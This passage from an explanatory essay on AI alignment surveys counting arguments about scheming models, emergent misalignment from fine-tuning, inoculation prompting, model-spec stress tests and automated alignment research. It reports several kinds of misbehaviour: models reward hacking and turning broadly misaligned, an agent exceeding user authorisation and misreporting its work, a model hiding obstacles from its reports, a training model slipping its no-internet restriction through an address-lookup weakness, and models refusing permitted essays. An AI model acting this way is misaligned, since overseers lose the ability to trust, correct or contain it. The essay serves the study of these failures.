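Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had presented his own counting argument, objected to counting functions. He would instead count parameter settings, because simple functions tend to be produced by more of them, or weight programs by their length.

Suppose a computer file holds 20,000 bits, and a program for addition takes up 1,000 of them. The other 19,000 can be anything, so 2<sup>19,000</sup> versions of the file add correctly. A program that just stores the 992 training answers needs about 14,200 bits for them, at 14.3 bits each. That leaves at most 5,800 bits free, including any that determine what the program does on new problems. Files that add therefore outnumber files that memorise by at least 2<sup>13,200</sup> to one. This count predicts that a network will generalise, so the parody doesn't apply to it.

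The same method can still favour schemers. Suppose a model stores its goal as a 50-bit string, and every string encodes a goal. A few strings encode the pursuit of gold coins or reward, while most encode goals that a model could pursue better with more power. If the bits are random, the goal will probably lead to scheming. But this assumes that a neural network stores its goal in such a string and that training leaves the string random. Hubinger accepts that program length is only a simplified model of what neural networks favour. Nobody has shown that more parameter settings of a real network lead to scheming than to the alternatives.

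Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes two well-known problems with the formal theory that weights hypotheses by program length. The weights depend on the choice of an idealised computer, which is roughly a choice of programming language, and no program can compute them exactly. One response to the first problem is that different choices lead to the same predictions as more data come in. This doesn't help with schemers, because if a schemer and an honest model behave identically throughout training, the data leave the odds between them unchanged, as they did for the two goals in CoinRun. The choice of language could then determine which one looks more likely.

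### Simpler goals and extra reasoning

If training favours simplicity, schemers might have an advantage because almost any goal can motivate scheming, including a very simple one. Carlsmith doubts that this advantage is large. Any capable model has to represent coins, honesty and reward to understand its tasks, so making one of them its goal only requires pointing to something it already represents. Even if the model had 2<sup>50</sup> concepts, a pointer would need no more than 50 bits on average. If each parameter stores one bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the capacity of a model with a trillion parameters.

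Whether 50 bits matter depends on why training favours simplicity. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters that can be used to increase reward, saving 50 out of a trillion is negligible. But if training resembles filling a file with random bits, a goal that takes 50 fewer bits is 2<sup>50</sup>, or about 10<sup>15</sup>, times as probable. Experiments with random parameters in small networks found something like the second effect for whole functions, but didn't measure it for goals.

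Schemers are also at a disadvantage because they have to do more reasoning. A schemer must work out that doing well in training serves its aims, and keep checking whether an apparent chance to seize power is real or a trap. Carlsmith imagines a model that can take fewer than 10,000 consecutive steps for each input and spends at least ten of them, or about 0.1 per cent of its computation, deciding to do well. By a separate estimate, representing a concept such as honesty takes at most 0.0001 per cent of its parameters. He therefore guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

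The comparison is weak, as Carlsmith partly acknowledges by calling it a toy calculation. The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how much reward a model would gain from either amount. A model that writes out thousands of intermediate steps would also use a smaller share of them to decide to do well, although its developers might then be able to read the decision.

Even a small disadvantage for schemers could matter over a long training run. Carlsmith supposes that there are 2<sup>100</sup> schemer-like goals for every non-schemer goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals that remain, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million. But the steps can change the odds this way only if gradient descent favours non-schemers, either because they earn more reward or for some other reason.

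### Is a goal separate from behaviour?

Someone might reject spreading probability evenly over functions but still want to spread it evenly over goals. Belrose and Pope consider a defence of this based on the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal that we may assign equal probabilities only to the more fundamental quantities, those that explain the others. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, the rule could apply to goals but not to behaviour, and the parody would no longer be a fair comparison.

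The defence requires what Belrose and Pope call goal realism, the view that a model has an underlying goal more fundamental than its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a model has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and that saying it has a goal is a way of summarising those habits.

They argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate component that could hold any goal, because the model would have to keep information that is useless for its present task in case it became useful for some other goal. They also doubt that an internal objective would have much effect on what a system does. For example, a hospital program might ask a language model for many plans for an operation, score each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit and pick the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, it might pick one in which staff keep cleaning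 the operating room and never operate. That plan would be chosen because of a flaw in the scoring rather than because the program had found a clever way to avoid lawsuits.

Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at small black dots, which are usually flies. Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog is aiming at flies or at dots, because both aims catch the same number of flies. Belrose and Pope answer that the frog has no such precise aim. Evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet.

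This answer works only if those situations resemble the ones in training. The CoinRun agent behaved correctly until the coin was moved, and then it failed to collect it, whether we describe the agent as having a habit of running right or a goal of reaching the right-hand end. Similarly, a reductionist can describe scheming as a pattern of good behaviour that ends when a real opportunity for power appears. Reductionism weakens the case that goals are the natural thing to count, but training still does not determine later behaviour.

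Carlsmith objects that goals do explain some behaviour. A woman may buy a plane ticket because she wants to go to New York and knows the ticket will get her there. A model that planned this way would have a goal in a fairly strong sense. But he agrees that the model's structure matters. If it is a tangle of habits that training has directed at short episodes, turning it into a schemer would mean redirecting many of them at once. This makes scheming less likely than it would be in a model whose goal could be changed on its own.

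### Newer versions of the dispute

The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, renewed the argument. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, compares the book's reasoning to the creationist claim that a working protein is too improbable to have evolved. That claim treats evolution as a single random draw, but selection works in small steps, and working proteins resemble one another. For example, the proteins that let people see red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so one can evolve from the other. Gyges argues that AI developers likewise start from existing models and human data rather than picking minds at random.

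This is a good reply to anyone who infers disaster from the sheer number of possible minds, but it works less well against Carlsmith, who counts only models that have already passed selection. The structure Gyges describes makes training more likely to produce models that resemble earlier models and human writing. That could help, but it could also hurt, since human writing includes plenty of ambition and deceit.

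In comments written after GPT-5's release in August 2025, one critic of Belrose and Pope's essay asks what counting contributes once the possibilities have unequal weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible value for its chance of heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 60 per cent. The critic adds that moving the game's coin in a few training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels.

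Another commenter replies that CoinRun agents couldn't scheme. If a model understands its training and can plan far ahead, every long-term goal fits the training data, because the model can best achieve that goal by giving the right answers for now. On this view, the argument concerns only models that can already deceive, so it doesn't matter that such models are rare among possible networks.

The reply identifies a real difference between the two cases, but it proves less than it seems to. If we assume that a model is already able to deceive, training doesn't have to develop that ability, but using it still takes extra work. A model could have the ability and not use it, just as most people who are able to plan a fraud don't. The assumption also doesn't show that training gives the model a long-term goal.

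Some defenders of counting argue that the choice of measure hardly matters, since friendly goals get a small share under almost any reasonable one. This argument still relies on counting, because "almost any" is a count of measures, and a real training process has one particular set of tendencies, however many others one could imagine. The argument would be convincing if the measures came from studies of how networks learn and still gave friendly goals a small share. Weinreich and colleagues' count of mutation orders was informative because they had measured which steps selection would allow, and nobody has comparable measurements for the goals of large models.

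### What evidence about training would help?

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, so their estimate depends on their claims about the biases of training. They claim that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poor at long chains of reasoning. They also claim that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues.

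Both claims are relevant, but neither settles the question. A model that writes out its reasoning isn't limited to the steps it can perform in one pass. Language models also respond very differently to two instructions that differ only by the word "not", so a general bias toward smooth functions doesn't prevent sharp changes that training rewards.

A more direct test would use small models and a task in which honest play and a hidden long-term strategy earn the same reward. Researchers could vary how many long-term goals the hidden strategy would serve, say from 10 to 1,000, and train many models with each number. If hidden strategies became more common as the number of goals grew, that would support the counting argument. If their frequency stayed the same, that would suggest training settles on a type of strategy before a particular goal, so the number of goals doesn't affect which type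 it produces.

Knowing which unintended goals models learn would also be informative. Carlsmith points out that some simplicity arguments imply that a model trained only to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, if that were the simplest long-term goal, though he is sceptical of this. If unintended goals are always close to something that mattered in training, as running right was in CoinRun, then training can't produce most of the goals in the count. The counting argument would then depend on how many of the nearby goals are long-term.

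Researchers could test whether needing extra reasoning makes hidden strategies less likely by giving models less time to think and seeing whether those strategies become rarer. To test whether a model's goal is separate from its skills, they could look for the part of the network that represents the goal and alter it. If the model then pursued the new goal just as skilfully, that would be evidence that the two are separate.

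The frequency of scheming is harder to measure than other differences between training runs because a successful schemer looks like a well-behaved model. Even if 300 models pass a test, we can infer a limit on the rate of scheming only if the test would have exposed a schemer. Researchers can check this by deliberately training some models to scheme and seeing how many the test detects.

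## Can developers settle the behaviour that training leaves open?

After a model's initial training, developers can further constrain what it does. They can block some outputs, train the model on extra examples, or write principles and train it to follow them. Blocking is a hard constraint, but it mostly controls the form of an answer. Extra training and written principles can affect the content, but they only make some answers more likely.

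### Restricting answers to a format

Suppose a company uses a language model to check invoices, and its accounting software can read only two answers, {"paid": true} and {"paid": false}. Both are in JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. The company could instruct the model to use this format, but the model might still add a polite sentence that the software can't read.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter method, constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to a permitted answer. It sets the probability of all others to zero, so the finished answer always has the right form. According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), companies such as OpenAI have built this into their services, and developers can describe the format they want in a standard language, JSON Schema.

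The restriction leaves open only whether the customer has paid, and the model can still get that wrong. The restriction can also exclude the best answer. Suppose the invoice is illegible, and without the restriction the model would say so 90 per cent of the time, answer "true" 6 per cent of the time and "false" 4 per cent. With the restriction, it answers "true" 60 per cent of the time and "false" 40 per cent. The software accepts either answer, and nobody learns that the invoice was illegible. Permitting a third value, "unclear", would help, but the developer has to anticipate the need for it.

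Blocking tokens one at a time can also change which of the permitted answers is most likely. Suppose the format allows only "paid" and "partly paid", and each word is one token. Without constraints, the model would answer "partly refunded" 89.1 per cent of the time, "paid" 10 per cent and "partly paid" 0.9 per cent. If the company discarded every invalid answer, about 92 per cent of the remaining answers would be "paid". With constrained decoding, the model still starts with "partly" 90 per cent of the time, because that word can begin a permitted answer. The program then blocks "refunded", so all of those answers become "partly paid".

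*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) calls such a method minimally invasive if the model can still produce every valid answer it could have produced without the restriction. The invoice example meets this standard because both permitted answers remain possible, but their odds have changed from about 11 to 1 in favour of "paid" to 9 to 1 against it. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains that most methods are designed to stay close to the model's original probabilities because the program usually has no measure of how useful an answer is.

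A suitable format often improves results. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) used 100 tasks that each required a particular JSON structure. Models did better when restricted to valid JSON than when unrestricted, and best when restricted to the exact structure. The researchers excluded one task because its official answer just copied the format description, which was valid JSON but "clearly not the intended output".

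### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's parameters. It can therefore affect answers to questions that don't resemble any of the examples.

In a 2025 study described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks for which all the answers contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model unrelated questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Its answers sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 per cent of them were misaligned in this way, rising to 65 per cent when the researchers made the prompts resemble programming tasks. They called this emergent misalignment.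 According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model designed for programming.

Betley's group used two controls. In the first, users made the same requests but received secure code. Models trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, so training on code wasn't enough to cause the problem. In the second, the answers contained the same insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. These models didn't become broadly misaligned in the original tests either, so the insecure code wasn't enough on its own.

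The researchers suggested that the request matters because it explains the flaws. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for someone who asked for it to show students, but hiding a flaw that nobody asked for suggests that the assistant is malicious. The original examples fitted both a model that writes bad code and a model that harms people generally, much as the CoinRun levels fitted two goals. The examples contained no questions about history or medicine, so something else influenced the model's answers to those questions, presumably what it had learned from earlier text about the kind of person who would hide flaws in code.

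### Giving permission for reward hacking

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In a 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models that learned to "reward hack", or earn reward in ways their developers didn't intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The models also became misaligned in situations unrelated to the hacks.

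The researchers then changed the training prompt to say that such hacks were acceptable. The models still earned reward by hacking, but Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the tests didn't include the new instruction. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic said it had started using it to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think it breaks an association the model learned in earlier training between cheating and other bad behaviour.

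The reward was the same with both prompts, so it can't explain why the models behaved differently elsewhere. The reward made hacking more likely, but a sentence in the prompt largely determined what else the models learned from hacking.

### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training on good examples afterwards, and changing the prompt so that the behaviour seems acceptable. All three worked on ordinary questions, but the results differed when the researchers made the questions resemble the training examples, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code.

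| Model and training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts resembling the training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only (the 2025 study) | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversations | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose | near zero | 7.1% |
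| GPT-4.1, secure code | near zero | near zero |

The result in the fourth row changes the conclusion from the second control. The prompts in that test stated that the answer would not intentionally contain errors, yet they resembled the training examples closely enough to bring out misaligned answers. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

A model that is malicious everywhere would do badly on the helpful conversations, so good examples rule it out, but they don't rule out a model that is malicious only when a prompt looks like a programming task. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

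The cues can be hard to guess. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When the researchers later asked the model for its name in this format, it answered "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. To prevent this, they trained new models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, most of the new models never or almost never gave the name, but with it they gave it nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led the models to give the name in a substantial share of answers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from zero in some models to 90 per cent in others, although the models differed only in their random seeds.

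These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the problem may be less severe in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own answers and write out their reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers to trivia questions instead of another model's, misaligned answers under the exact training prompt fell from 21.6 to 11.6 per cent. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate in DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. But MacDiarmid's group saw a related problem in their more realistic setting. After they trained the reward-hacking models to behave well in conversations, the misalignment disappeared from tests that resembled conversations, while up to 70 per cent of it remained on some tests in which the models carried out tasks.

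A clean result on standard questions is weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompts that contain a cue. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 100 attempts at each of eight questions, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate of misaligned answers is about 0.4 per cent, but this bound applies only to those questions as worded. A developer who knew what was wrong with the training data could include the right cues in the test prompts, but she might prefer to remove the bad examples from the data.

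### Written specifications

A model specification, or constitution, is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. It usually combines broad principles, such as honesty, with rules for particular situations. Developers often have a language model judge answers against the document, then use those judgments as a training signal.

A specification can therefore fail to settle behaviour either because its text does not identify a single best answer or because training does not get the model to give the answer it identifies. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for both problems.

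The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write a request for each pair in which the two values conflict, plus two versions in which the user leans towards one value or the other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats. An assistant can't fully follow those instructions and also fully protect the company's interests.

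The researchers discarded failed attempts, then selected 300,000 varied requests from the more than 410,000 that remained. They gave these to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 cases, or about 73 per cent. There was substantial disagreement across most of the models in more than 70,000, or about 23 per cent. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

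Models from different companies may also disagree because their developers want different things. The five OpenAI models in the study are a better test of whether a written specification settles behaviour, because OpenAI trained them all to follow the same one. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with it. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or couldn't tell.

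| Requests | All five OpenAI models pass | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five quite different answers all fail, there may be no answer that would pass. Zhang and colleagues found such cases when a user asks for information that could be dangerous but also has legitimate research uses. Providing it violates the specification's safety principles, while refusing violates the principle of assuming the best intentions. The principles contradict each other in these cases, like the requirements that no triple of numbers could meet.

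The last row (17.9 per cent) covers the opposite problem, where the text permits widely different answers. In one example, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternative. The judges accepted all five answers, although some were clearly more useful.

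The judges often disagreed about what the text required. Any two agreed on between 68 and 77 per cent of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. One judge accepted the result because it contained nothing false, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The failure rate also depends heavily on how one combines the judgments. Among the requests that caused the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7 per cent of the time by majority vote, but 49.4 per cent if one judge's objection was enough.

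Some failures have causes other than the specification's wording. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification asks models to present views from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a conflict between this instruction and the principle of factual accuracy. But the specification also includes a similar example about a tobacco company in which the model should help, so the models may instead have refused because training hadn't taught them to apply it.

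Where the text leaves an answer open, something else settles it, often consistently. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini tended towards emotional depth and the OpenAI and xAI models towards efficiency.

More detailed rules would help with some of these gaps, but developers can't write a rule for every conflict. The 3,307 values form about 5.5 million pairs, and each pair can conflict in many situations. Ranking the principles takes less work and resolves direct contradictions. But if safety outranks assuming good intentions, a judge still has to decide which requests are unsafe.

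### An agent that exceeded its instructions

Specifications matter more when models act on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

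The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A request such as "get this program working" doesn't specify whether the agent may install new software or use someone else's account. Users find it tiresome when an agent asks about every step, but an agent that never asks will eventually do something they wouldn't have allowed. Training against giving up may have caused the overreach, but OpenAI had yet to investigate the cause.

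On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed similarly to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appears to cover this problem. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1, so OpenAI had known about this kind of failure for nearly two months without fully fixing it. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results on the other evaluations less reassuring.

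OpenAI has also restricted what its models can reach. In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model in training was supposed to have no internet access. Mint reports that the model used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to get around the restriction and reach a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the company resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.

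Complete disconnection, like constrained decoding, doesn't depend on what the model has learned. The September restriction was meant to work the same way, but it blocked only the routes its designers had thought of. Disconnecting a model is impractical for many uses, though, because customers want agents that can use websites and other services.

### Ten failures that researchers could measure

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* for problems that developers have already identified. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten such problems in small models (2 to 7 billion parameters). The problems included deception, flattery, made-up facts and reward hacking.

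Five agents worked on each problem at once. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the model with it, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score was based on how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks. These fractions were combined as a geometric mean, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easier benchmarks. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas the ordinary average would be 53 per cent.

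For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They nearly always helped in Petri, a test where another model invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for ideas from human researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

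The mitigation was only partial in two further runs on flattery, where the full system closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. When the agents could improve their score on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so success depends on people having measured a problem in several ways.

In an experiment closer to commercial practice, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and rejected any data that made one of the ten problems significantly worse. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an alignment test covering all ten, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released.

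### Do the fixes reach failures nobody has named?

Researchers tested these methods in new situations, but only on the problems the methods were meant to reduce. To test a method for reducing deception, for instance, they gave the model new opportunities to deceive. The method's success doesn't show whether the model also became less likely to do something harmful that nobody was measuring.

There is some reason to hope that developers can, because emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects, and the same could be true of training for good behaviour. In the experiments with insecure code, replacing a tenth of the examples with helpful conversations almost eliminated misaligned answers to ordinary questions on any subject. But some misalignment remained when prompts contained particular cues, so such an improvement can be incomplete without anyone noticing.

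Fixing one problem can also cause another. Chen and colleagues mention that training models to answer consistently can reinforce bad tendencies they already have. In their experiments, all ten reported methods lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The study's safeguard against loss of ability didn't reject these methods because, with 200 test items, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers would have missed a similar decline in anything they weren't measuring.

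They acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark, and that they haven't tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a concern about also leaving the search for such failures to AI. If people reject the mistakes they notice in automated research, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones people are bad at noticing. Having several AI systems check one another may not help much, because systems with similar training can make the same errors.

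Researchers could get a first estimate by treating a known failure as if it were unknown. They could train a model to reduce nine of the ten problems, measure the tenth, and repeat the process, leaving out a different problem each time. If the omitted problem usually improved, that would suggest the fixes have a broader effect. But all ten problems are well known and tested in similar ways, so they may have more in common with one another than with a failure nobody has thought of.

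A better test would use failures discovered later. Developers could keep copies of a model from before and after each round of fixes, as Lenski's group keeps frozen bacteria. When a new kind of failure is discovered, developers could measure it in both copies. Nobody could have tailored the fixes to that failure, so over many discoveries the comparisons would show how often fixing known problems also reduces unknown ones.
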